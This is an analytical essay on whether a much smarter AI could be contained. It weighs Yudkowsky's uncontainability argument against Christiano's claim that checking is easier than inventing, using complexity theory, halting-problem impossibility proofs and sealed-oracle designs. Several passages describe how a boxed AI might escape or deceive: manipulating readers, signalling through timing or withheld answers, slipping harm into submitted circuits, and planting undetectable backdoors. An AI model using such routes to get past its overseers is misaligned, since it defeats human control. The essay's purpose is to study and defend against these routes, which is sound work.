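# Whether checking is easier than inventing: a reply to the claim that a smarter AI cannot be contained

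## What strong uncontainability claims, and the reply that checking is easier

Strong cognitive uncontainability is a concept from AI alignment theory, the study of how to make very capable AI systems do what people intend. An agent is strongly uncontainable, relative to us, when it knows facts we lack and can use them to win by methods we would not expect to work even if we were shown them beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a wiki for explanatory articles. It matters to whether people could control a much smarter AI, because guards who cannot recognize an escape plan when they see it cannot be relied on to stop it. One reply is that checking something is easier than inventing it. On this view, defenders do not need to think of the attack or understand how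 it works, as long as they can tell that something has gone wrong.

### Uncontainable in which domain, and to whom

The strong form builds on a weaker one. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind and cannot predict sharply what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable therefore depends on the observer and the domain. Yudkowsky's example is a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

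The classic cause of uncontainability is what Yudkowsky calls Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself, so a weaker player can't predict its moves exactly. But a program doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to surprise them. It can be less competent overall and still do so by searching a region of possibilities that people handle badly. Greater intelligence isn't always enough, either. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for people to play perfectly, so even a flawless machine can only draw against a person who has learned the basic strategies.

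That holds only if the agent can do nothing except make moves in the game. An agent that could make its transistors act as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent would have options that no analysis of tic-tac-toe covers. Yudkowsky calls this larger kind of field a rich domain. A domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, when its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and when what we know of its mechanics does not let us easily rule outcomes out. His examples range from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as pure logic to real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe is richer than logical Go because a player can bribe, distract or drug a physical opponent, or do anything else one person can do to another across a table.

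Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* counts a domain as rich if additional computing power keeps finding better solutions, so a large domain is not necessarily a rich one. If a domain has only one good solution, and the others are equally poor and give no clue to where it is, a very capable agent may do no better than a human.

Yudkowsky thinks that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or might be for all we know. As a working rule, he would assign at least a one-in-three probability of being cognitively uncontainable to any superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a machine that can only report whether statements have proofs in standard set theory. This rule is a precaution, not an estimate from data, and he marked the page as a work in progress.

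### The blueprint and the missing physics

Yudkowsky defines an agent as strongly uncontainable if it can conceive strategies that run through parts of the causal world we cannot currently model, and has actions available that reach those parts. An agent that understood some undiscovered physics but had no way of acting on it would fail the second condition. Observers of a strongly uncontainable agent lack facts, and more imagination would not help them. They could learn the agent's exact strategy and still think the strategy unlikely to work until someone told them further background facts.

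Let K be everything the observer knows and F the facts the observer is missing. Then P(success | plan, K) is low and P(success | plan, K, F) is high, even though the observer has the whole plan in both cases.

Yudkowsky's usual example is a person from the 10th century who is asked how somebody from the 20th might cool a house. He understands the problem and has decent ideas, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. He would not think of air conditioning, even if he thought faster. Suppose that by luck he imagines an exact blueprint for an air conditioner, with a closed loop of pipe containing a fluid, a motor that compresses the fluid on one stretch of the loop, and a narrow passage beyond which the fluid can expand again. The machine works because compression makes the fluid hot enough to shed heat outdoors, and expansion then makes it cold enough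 to absorb heat indoors. The observer does not know how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, so even with a complete and correct blueprint he has no more reason to expect cold air from this arrangement of pipes than from any other.

The observer lacks knowledge that an explanation would supply. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a superintelligence would also have methods that nobody could explain to a human even afterwards, just as nobody could explain the air conditioner to a chimpanzee. Strong uncontainability does not require such methods.

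There are two general arguments for expecting an advanced AI to surpass us as the 20th century surpassed the 10th. The first is that we know little about some domains. If a field is complicated and full of unexplored pathways, and past discoveries in it came as surprises, an agent that learns it better than we have will probably find things we could not have foreseen. Yudkowsky's example is human psychology. The second is an induction over history. People in the 10th century could not have set bounds on what people in the 20th would be able to do, although they were the same species, and Yudkowsky asks why ours should be the first generation to know the real laws of the universe.

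The induction is suggestive but loose. A civilisation spent a thousand years opening that gap, by experiment as well as thought, and a single AI on a guarded computer might have neither the time nor the laboratory. The induction also compares technologies in general, whereas a defender usually cares about a few specific outcomes. Yudkowsky lists arguments on the other side too. One concerns domains whose rules we know well, such as chemistry, where no reagent will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. Another is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, which is weak evidence of a limit on what any agent can achieve.

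Yudkowsky concludes that an agent may be strongly uncontainable in some domains and not in others. For an AI inside a computational sandbox with no rich output channel, he leaves open whether the highest probability of real containment that anyone could reasonably claim, under the best conditions, is closer to 20% or 80%.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether people can check an AI's work

Yudkowsky was less tentative in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a numbered list of reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone on the present course. MIRI hosts a later edited version. Four items on the list relate to checking.

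According to Item 28, we cannot go through all the possibilities an AI considers, or see all the consequences of what it produces, because it is smarter than us in whatever domain we use it in. Item 29 adds that people cannot inspect an output and determine whether its consequences will be good, because its effects play out in the real world, which is huge and only partly known to us.

Item 30 is about what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a deed large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that if we can't already perform such an act, the AI must have worked out something about the world that we don't know, at least that its actions lead to that result. We therefore couldn't trace all the results of those actions from our own knowledge. An AI whose actions we could fully understand before it took them would, he argues, be much weaker than humans in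 that domain. He concludes that no AI can produce a pivotal output that people could check first and then safely use.

In item 36, Yudkowsky returns to the air conditioner example, now with a 13th-century observer, and applies it to the human operators, whose minds he counts among the domains we understand poorly. He infers that keeping an AI in a box can work only for relatively weak systems. He has since kept the general position. In the online *Resources for Chapter 6* of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares describe trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair".

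Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered "AGI Ruin" within the year. He thought it was probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to claim that people could not verify such AI contributions. In his view, the claim fits badly with practical experience of research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. When a reader asked for examples, Christiano gave several, and the conditions he attached matter as much as the examples.

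- **Physics.** It is easier to verify that quantum mechanics or general relativity explains the known phenomena well than to come up with either theory. It is likewise easier to verify how results from the Large Hadron Collider support a claim than to design and build the collider.
- **Hardware.** Verifying that someone has built a good graphics processor or quantum computer is much easier than building one. Christiano called this completely clear where the checker can run experiments on the machine. For judging a design and a manufacturing process he thought it almost certainly true, but said that he had less first-hand experience.
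- **Software.** Checking that a programmer has done a good job is easier than writing the program, given that the checker can use the program, get clear explanations of what the programmer did and why, and have the programmer write good tests as well.

Somebody then asked whether the rule holds when the maker wants to deceive. Christiano answered that a person who tries hard to produce something people will *think* is useful hardware will typically end up producing useful hardware. A convincing fake is possible but apparently much harder to produce, and recognising a sound argument that the fake is useless is easier than making the fake.

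Critics of the list reasonably objected that expertise often consists in knowing what to look for, so a non-expert will not ask the right questions about the work. Even competent readers can miss a subtle flaw. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error, and Kempe was not trying to deceive anyone. Another reader granted that checking is much easier than inventing but denied that it is generally easy *enough*. This is probably the sharpest objection, because one task can be far easier than another and still be out of reach. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, guesses that Christiano's underlying intuition is the stronger claim that verifying solutions is in some sense easy. The comparison has a mathematical counterpart in the question of whether P equals NP, which asks whether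 a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

### Plans, certificates and effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly arguing about different things, because "verification" covers several activities. A *plan check* evaluates a plan before anyone carries it out. A *certificate check* examines a proof or other evidence that comes with a claim. An *effect check* measures what has happened, whether or not the checker knows how it came about.

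The four items of "AGI Ruin" deal mostly with plan checks. Item 29 is about inspecting an output to foresee its consequences, item 30 about understanding a sequence of actions "before it executes", and item 36 about an observer who sees the design in advance. Christiano's examples mostly involve other kinds of check. He is most confident about hardware when the tester can run the machine, which is an effect check, and more cautious about judging the design. A physicist who tests a theory against known phenomena compares its predictions with measurements. The explanations and tests that a programmer supplies are an informal certificate.

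A strongly uncontainable agent defeats plan checks by definition. If P(success | plan, K) is low for a plan that will succeed, a reviewer who relies on K will pass a dangerous plan as harmless. A cautious reviewer might refuse every plan he does not fully understand, but he would then give up whatever the AI could do beyond his own understanding (item 30). This policy also fails to protect him when he wrongly thinks he understands a plan. A 10th-century official could mistake the air conditioner's blueprint for odd plumbing, decide that plumbing is harmless, and approve it.

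The definition does not apply to effect checks. Once the machine is running, the 10th-century householder can feel that the room is cold. He needs P(the room is cold | what his skin feels, K), which includes neither the plan nor the missing physics. Yudkowsky remarks that for most real-world problems, the best solutions available using the full power of modern science would arguably have been impossible to verify in the 10th century. That is plausible if it means verifying a solution in advance, but it would be false if it meant checking the result while standing in the finished room.

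In chess, too, a novice who cannot follow any of a program's moves can still recognise checkmate, because the rule is short and he knows it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* contains a related observation about prediction. If an agent's past actions have had consequences that we can describe briefly, we may infer that it aims at such consequences and expect more of them, even if we cannot predict its next action.

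Certificates are a more mixed case. An engineer from the 20th century could hand the householder a pump and let him feel that air warms when he compresses it and cools when it expands. That would supply some of the missing facts F in a form he could test, and the blueprint would begin to look promising. With a formal proof, the checker instead confirms that each step follows from the one before, without needing to know how the prover found them. But a proof establishes its conclusion only from its assumptions, and checking the steps won't reveal whether those assumptions describe the world correctly.

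The cold room is also an easier case than a defender can usually expect. The householder wanted a result, knew how to recognise it, and lost nothing by waiting, but he would not have known to look for refrigerant leaking from the pipes. A defender is trying to prevent harm, so the effect he is watching for is the start of that harm, and he has to see it while he can still act. In item 3 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky gives a separate argument against waiting to see what happens, which is that a sufficiently catastrophic error with a sufficiently powerful system leaves nobody to learn from it.

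### The reply in premises

The defenders here are people and institutions facing an AI that they might not control. A laboratory that runs the AI can refuse to execute an output, require a proof first, or switch the machine off. Others, such as a bank, a hospital or a government office, may encounter the AI only through its effects on their accounts and computers. They have no plan to read and no authority to demand a certificate, so they can only check those effects.

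Christiano was defending the use of AI contributions to research, and in his examples somebody submits work for approval. Catching an AI that does not announce its attack is a different task, and carrying his point over to it takes additional premises. Written out, the reply is this:

1. The defenders can state, in terms they understand, the outcomes they must prevent, even though they cannot list the ways of bringing those outcomes about.
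2. Any attack that leads to such an outcome changes something that the defenders monitor.
3. Their instruments and barriers work as they believe, even against influences that run through physics they do not know.
4. The change shows while they can still stop the attack or repair the damage.
5. The people who read the evidence and decide what to do judge it correctly, even when the AI is trying to mislead them.
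6. Where waiting for effects is too dangerous, the defenders can withhold permission until the AI supplies a certificate, and checking that certificate takes no more knowledge or effort than they have.

*Conclusion:* the defenders can contain the AI without inventing its attacks or understanding them.

The reply depends on premises 2 and 4 where the defenders rely on effects, and on premise 6 where they rely on certificates. In both cases it also depends on the other three premises. For instance, a certificate about software gives little assurance if the hardware can do things that the certificate's model leaves out. The relevant premises must all hold for any single attack, so an attacker needs only one of them to fail.

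Christiano's hardware example meets the effect-check premises so readily that they are easy to overlook. The buyer knows what a good processor should do and can test it on a bench, under physics that engineers have used for decades. The result arrives soon enough to send the chip back, and the chip doesn't try to persuade the buyer. None of these conditions is guaranteed with an AI that has strategies of its own. Yudkowsky particularly disputes the step from measurements to safety. In item 19 of "AGI Ruin" he points out that nobody knows a function of a webcam's picture that gives the right result only in worlds where the people outside its view are safe.

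## What complexity theory says about finding and checking

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory a computation needs grow with the size of the problem, makes the comparison between inventing and checking precise. The precise version is narrower than the everyday one and fits some of the defender's tasks much better than others.

### P, NP and certificates

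Complexity theory deals mainly with yes-or-no questions. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, one question in NP is whether a road map contains a route of under 500 kilometres through twenty given towns. A suitable route is a certificate, because anyone can follow it on the map and add up the distances. Formally, a question about an input x is in NP if there is a polynomial-time test R such that the answer is yes exactly when R(x, y) is true for some certificate y of polynomial length. Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer that can answer the question in polynomial time needs no certificate.

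The standard example is satisfiability. A formula has variables, each of which is true or false, and clauses, each of which requires at least one of its entries to hold. In the version known as 3-SAT every clause has three entries:

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄) and (not x₁ or not x₃ or not x₄)

Making x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ and x₄ false satisfies this formula. The first clause holds because x₁ is true, the second because x₂ is true, and the third because x₃ is false. Four variables allow only sixteen assignments, but 100 variables allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A machine that tried a billion billion assignments every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Checking one proposed assignment takes a single pass over the clauses, which for 400 clauses means looking up at most 1,200 entries.

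The figure of 40,000 years exaggerates the difficulty because it assumes trying every possibility. Computer scientists have long had randomised methods whose worst-case time for 3-SAT grows roughly as 1.31ⁿ, or about 5 × 10¹¹ steps for 100 variables, and ordinary solving programs solve most formulas of this size in well under a second. Finding may seem harder than checking only because nobody has yet discovered a good method. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. For other problems the gap remains. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible,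 while checking a proposed pair takes a fraction of a second.

### What a proof that P ≠ NP would give a defender

Most computer scientists expect that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved it. The conjecture concerns only the worst cases as inputs grow without limit. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every satisfiability problem, but a fast method could still exist for nearly every formula that people meet in practice. Nor does P ≠ NP imply anything about a single formula or a fixed size, such as 100 variables. Encryption needs more than P ≠ NP because its underlying problems must be hard for randomly chosen keys, not only in the worst case. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, distinguishes the formal conjecture from the intuitive notion that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently verify. It argues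 that AI and other advances already deliver most of the benefits of P = NP while codes remain unbreakable.

Beliefs about how hard it is to find solutions rest much more on conjecture than on proof. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and it holds that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's method would be faster than exponential but not polynomial, so it would leave P versus NP open. A proof-checking program accepted the argument. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead a review, and asked people not to treat their participation as certification. Experts had not given a verdict by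 7 November, when *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) appeared. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, so even if the result is right, it does not make the formula with 100 variables easier to solve.

Later in November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that no human mathematician had checked its proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in response that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

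The reply to strong uncontainability doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. It needs checking to be easy, which depends on whether the defender's question is in NP. P ≠ NP would add that finding is sometimes hard, but this would reassure defenders only a little at best, since everyone assumes the opponent is good at finding things. If P equalled NP, defenders could find attacks about as easily as check them, and could also establish quickly that no attack exists. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out any general and efficient way of doing that.

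### One attack and every attack

Let S be the system being defended, let a be a possible attack, and let Harm(S, a) be the statement that a succeeds against S. Suppose for now that the defenders can quickly check whether Harm(S, a) is true, perhaps by running the attack against a copy of S.

The claim that an attack exists is then ∃a Harm(S, a), which has the form of an NP question. A working attack is a short certificate for this claim. The defenders can check it by trying it, without knowing how anyone thought of it.

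Defenders usually want to know the opposite, that no attack exists (∀a ¬Harm(S, a)). This has the form of a co-NP question, in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Here the certificate is a successful attack, which refutes the claim of safety. A failed attack establishes very little. Similarly, one satisfying assignment proves that the 100-variable formula is satisfiable, but the obvious way to show that it is not satisfiable is to list all 1.27 × 10³⁰ assignments and show that each one fails.

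Sometimes there is a shorter proof. If a formula requires x₁ to be true in one place and false in another, two lines are enough to show that nothing satisfies it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that proving a lack of solutions is typically harder, because it is difficult to know when one has looked hard enough, but that some problems have a certificate of infeasibility. Linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints that are all straight-line inequalities, is a standard example. Every true claim that no solution exists has a short certificate if and only if NP equals co-NP. Whether they are equal is also an open question, and most specialists expect the answer to be no. An engineer who helps design S can try to make it one of the cases where a short argument covers every attack at once.

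Real contests seldom end after one move. The attacker acts, the defender responds, the attacker adapts. To say that the defender can always cope is to say that for every first attack there is a response such that for every second attack there is a response, and so on:

∀a₁ ∃d₁ ∀a₂ ∃d₂ … Safe(S, a₁, d₁, a₂, d₂, …)

If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, questions of this form lead to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That much memory is enough because the computer can play through one line of the game, erase it, and reuse the space for the next. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, and probably much more. Chess on an n × n board is among its hardest problems if the rules limit a game to a polynomial number of moves, and is even harder without the limit.

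A claim of this kind has no obvious short certificate. The natural evidence is a complete strategy, and if the attacker has just two options in each of fifty rounds, that strategy must cover 2⁵⁰ sequences of attack, more than a quadrillion. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier can check the claim without going through the whole strategy by asking a strong prover random questions, but only if the prover takes part.

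An effect check avoids the universal quantifier. A bank that watches for unexplained withdrawals only has to check whether money is leaving an account now, which takes a single evaluation of what has happened. It doesn't have to settle whether some possible attack would empty the account. The co-NP form is therefore a problem for people who want assurance before they switch a system on, and much less of one for people who monitor it afterwards, provided they can recognize the harm in time.

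### Programs that halt, and numbers with hidden factors

John Wentworth has argued that "verification is easier than generation" gets its plausibility from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. In his view, the claim is much less impressive if it only covers problems that are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting of programs. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but impossible in general to verify that a given program halts.

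Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine whether a program halts. Suppose that one could. Somebody could then write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping for ever if the algorithm predicts that the program will halt and halting if it predicts that the program will loop for ever. Either way the algorithm is wrong about that program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

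The example didn't persuade Christiano. He thought it showed only that making a thing with some property can be easier than judging a borderline case, which a pile of sand would have illustrated just as well. A person who orders a pile more than six inches high and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can either measure it with very fine instruments or ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he receives will halt can "send it back". He doesn't need a method that works on every program, because he needs only one program that he can check.

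Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from adversaries. A maker who wants to deceive will look for cases that the reviewer wrongly thinks he has understood, and the reviewer will not send those back. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every flaw. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under the same penalty either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a fraud is enough for delegating work to an AI.

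Christiano also had an answer to the problem of the universal quantifier. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, because the defender has to cover everything while an attacker can concentrate on one spot. But it is quite easy to verify a *correct claim* that a particular hole exists, so other AI systems could search for holes and report them to people. Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. He said he had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found them relatively easy for a layperson to recognize once explained.

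Wentworth thought that such examples would mostly go unnoticed, so that not having seen any is very weak evidence. Christiano replied that people can look for vulnerabilities that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm and see whether they are common. Someone whose reasoning nobody can follow may also settle a dispute about software by breaking in. This seems right for software that people can test, because they can check the effect instead of the reasoning. Wentworth's point is strongest where no such test is possible.

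Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the proposal never verifies that the code is free of flaws. An AI reports a flaw, people fix it, and the AI reports another. Every step may be easy to check, but each report shows only that an attack exists, or ∃a Harm(S, a). When the reports stop, either no attacks remain or the searchers have failed to find them, and the defenders can't tell which without some further reason to trust the searchers.

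A different commenter objected to the halting example. Complexity classes such as NP are classes of questions, and a question does not come with a fixed way of proving its answers. Wentworth had chosen one in which the program arrives without evidence. If people may choose any valid proof system, checking can never be harder than finding, because the proof can be left empty and the verifier can run the solver itself. This is mathematically correct, but it is little help to a defender who is much weaker than the AI, because he can't run the solver. The more useful version requires the maker to supply a proof that the program halts, and lets the customer reject any proof that is too long or too hard to follow.

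Some objects are easy to make but hard to recognize, even though a short certificate exists. A semiprime is a number with exactly two prime factors, counting a repeated factor twice. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying two primes, but there is no known efficient way to confirm in general that a given large number is a semiprime without factoring it. Someone who is given the two factors can confirm it quickly. Similarly, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string from which the input is infeasible to recover. Anyone can choose a large prime and publish its hash, but it is very hard to tell from the string alone that the input was prime. The prime itself is the certificate, and the maker may keep it secret. This example requires hashes long enough, or primes limited enough in size, that most strings are not the hash of some prime by accident.

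The same asymmetry appears in machine learning. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect. Work from 2025 showed, also under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Two impossibility proofs about containment

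The halting problem is also the basis of a well-known argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine that runs a program R on the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to the output. The paper defines containment as requiring a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running R on D will harm humans. A controller would disable the program if the answer is yes and allow it otherwise.

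They prove that no algorithm can compute this function for every R and D. For any abstract computing machine T and any input I, they construct a program that runs T on I and then executes HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. They assume that running T harms nobody, because an abstract machine has no contact with the outside world. The program therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. An algorithm that could always predict harm would thus solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. To apply this result to containment, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any computer program, that its input can be arbitrarily complex, and that its language contains at least one explicit operation that harms humans.

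The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can predict the behaviour of some programs, and that approximate methods may have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. They also discuss busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify them at every size, and when the paper appeared, researchers had still not managed to analyse about 40 of the five-state machines. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, but the general problem remains undecidable.

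Harm(R, D), which the theorem rules out, must also predict harm before the program runs, and must do so for any program. A guard who watches the two-instruction program as it runs has an easier job, because he can wait and cut the power when it reaches HarmHumans(), without knowing whether T will ever halt. To do this, he must know which instruction does the harm and be quick enough to stop it. These requirements are premises 2 and 4 of the reply, and the halting problem has no bearing on either.

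*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint from June, collects a larger set of such results. It starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which generalises the halting problem. If a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that it applies to safety because safety concerns what the system does.

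Real computers are finite, and in the preprint Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can decide whether a single fixed finite system is safe, but adds that the problem can be PSPACE-hard, so the search may take impractically long in the worst case. To rule out a guarantee that covers every finite system, the preprint uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The proof describes the run of a computing machine as a finite grid of time steps and memory cells, and builds a logical sentence that some finite grid satisfies exactly when the machine halts. A general method for deciding which sentences hold in all finite structures would again solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound (never passing an unsafe system), complete (passing every safe one) and fast.

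The preprint also considers systems that rewrite themselves. If a rewriting rule meets certain conditions, including that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which rules out only a single method that works for all self-modifying systems. For example, a system that alternates forever between two harmless functions never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that it stays harmless.

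The preprint also shows that any tester who checks a finite set of cases, and approves every system that behaves correctly on them, will approve some system that misbehaves on every other case. The proof builds this system after the tester's cases are fixed and known. Secret, random tests would catch such widespread misbehaviour, but would probably miss a system that misbehaves on one rare input.

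Both papers are about verifiers that must give the right answer for every program, but a defender who is free to reject programs doesn't need such a verifier. He can accept only programs without loops or recursion, for example. These all halt, and he can quickly confirm from the code that a program qualifies. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's prevents this. His check is sound and fast but not complete, because it rejects many harmless programs. Many websites similarly refuse raw HTML from users, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless, and accept a simple markup language instead.

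Alfonseca and colleagues reject this solution for superintelligence. They argue that formal verification handles only highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, while a machine that is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general-purpose language and the state of the world as its input. But the defender can restrict what he accepts from the machine without restricting its internal workings. An AI of any complexity might submit a short program with a short proof. Gumbau Mezquita considers this a legitimate design but notes that it prevents the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity. How much useful work the AI could still do is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky's argument about pivotal acts implies that it could not do the most valuable part.

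Defenders who don't control the gate can't send an attack back and ask for a simpler one, so the opponent is free to choose the worst case.

### The predicate that nobody can write down

All of these results start with a test that somebody has already specified. In satisfiability, the clauses are part of the input. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine's language includes HarmHumans(), and Gumbau Mezquita starts with a given set of safe functions. NP also requires its test, R(x, y), to run in polynomial time.

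A reader of Wentworth's argument illustrated the gap with a shopping problem. Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula is probably harder than anything in NP, yet the method is easy to describe, since a computer can try every assignment and keep a tally. A shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values, however, can't readily verify that he has found it. More computing power wouldn't help, because he can't say what a computer should calculate. If he could write down a fast function that scored each refrigerator, the problem would be in P, because he could score them all and take the highest.

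A defender facing a strongly uncontainable agent is in a similar position. The only test of plans he can write down, Harm_K(S, a), relies on what he knows, K, while the true Harm(S, a) may also depend on the facts he is missing, F. Where the two differ, his test gives the wrong answer, however fast it runs.

Neither faster computers nor a proof that P equals NP would close this gap. With unlimited computing power, the defender could establish ∀a ¬Harm_K(S, a), but he would then know only that his system is safe in the world as K describes it. "Send it back" also doesn't help with a plan he wrongly thinks is harmless, like the air conditioner's blueprint.

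Effect checks still work without F, and a computer with suitable instruments can often carry them out with little effort. But he can write an effect check only for an outcome he already knows how to describe.

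## Checking what an untrusted AI submits: proofs, interactive proofs and debate

Checking protects a defender best when the AI can affect the world only by submitting answers and the defender can reject any answer he can't check. Complexity theorists have proved that a weaker party, the verifier, can learn a great deal by checking the claims of a strong party it doesn't trust, the prover.

### One bit from a sealed box

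Yudkowsky's strictest design of this kind is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard set of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* develops the design through a dialogue. Alice proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that the radio waves depend on currents in the AI's transistors. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate whoever reads the answers, so she limits each answer to a few bits. But if people ask which of two policies is better for the world, even one bit could steer them towards a policy that lets a hostile AI take over later.

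Alice's last design takes away the AI's choice of what to say:

1. People write down a theorem in ZF in advance.
2. The AI looks for a proof and sends what it finds to the verifier, a program that checks every step.
3. The verifier outputs 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise.
4. Thermite destroys the verifier, so nobody reads the proof.

Bob agrees that this might work. If the verifier has no bugs, it outputs 1 only for statements that have a proof, however clever the AI is. Whether a proof exists in ZF depends only on the axioms, so the AI can't change that, and it doesn't matter what facts about the world the operators lack.

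The AI still has some influence because it can withhold a proof it has found, so a 0 means only that no valid proof arrived. The AI might nudge its operators towards research that suits it by choosing which questions to leave unanswered. It could also signal through how long it takes to answer, but the operators can prevent this by always releasing the result at a fixed time. Any other leak from the box would be a side channel.

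### From one bit to a whole design

A commenter on the Arbital page said that the box is equivalent to a good program for solving satisfiability problems. Whether a theorem has a proof of under a million symbols is a question in NP, with the proof as its certificate, and the same box would work for any other question in NP. In a 2022 proposal that builds on this, written in response to "AGI Ruin", the operators might ask whether any circuit meets a given specification. The AI would send a circuit to the verifier, which would check it and release one bit.

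The operators presumably also want the circuit itself. But if thousands of circuits meet the specification, the AI could submit one that also does something harmful the specification doesn't mention. Under the proposal, the operators therefore ask for the shortest circuit description that passes and, among descriptions of equal length, the first in alphabetical order. Only one description fits, so the AI can't choose which circuit to submit.

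The operators can extract this description one bit at a time. They first establish its length, then ask whether any passing description of that length starts with 0. If so, they write down 0 and ask whether one starts with 00. If not, the first bit must be 1. A description of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 such questions. The operators can't treat silence as "no", because the AI could then keep quiet at chosen moments and lead them to a circuit of its choice. To accept a "no", they need a way to confirm that no suitable description exists, which is a co-NP claim and may have no short certificate.

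### Confirming a "no" by asking random questions

An interactive proof replaces the written certificate with a conversation. The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. That relabelling is a short certificate that they are isomorphic, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every pair of graphs that are not isomorphic. Ruling out every relabelling one by one is impractical, because two graphs of 50 points have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them.

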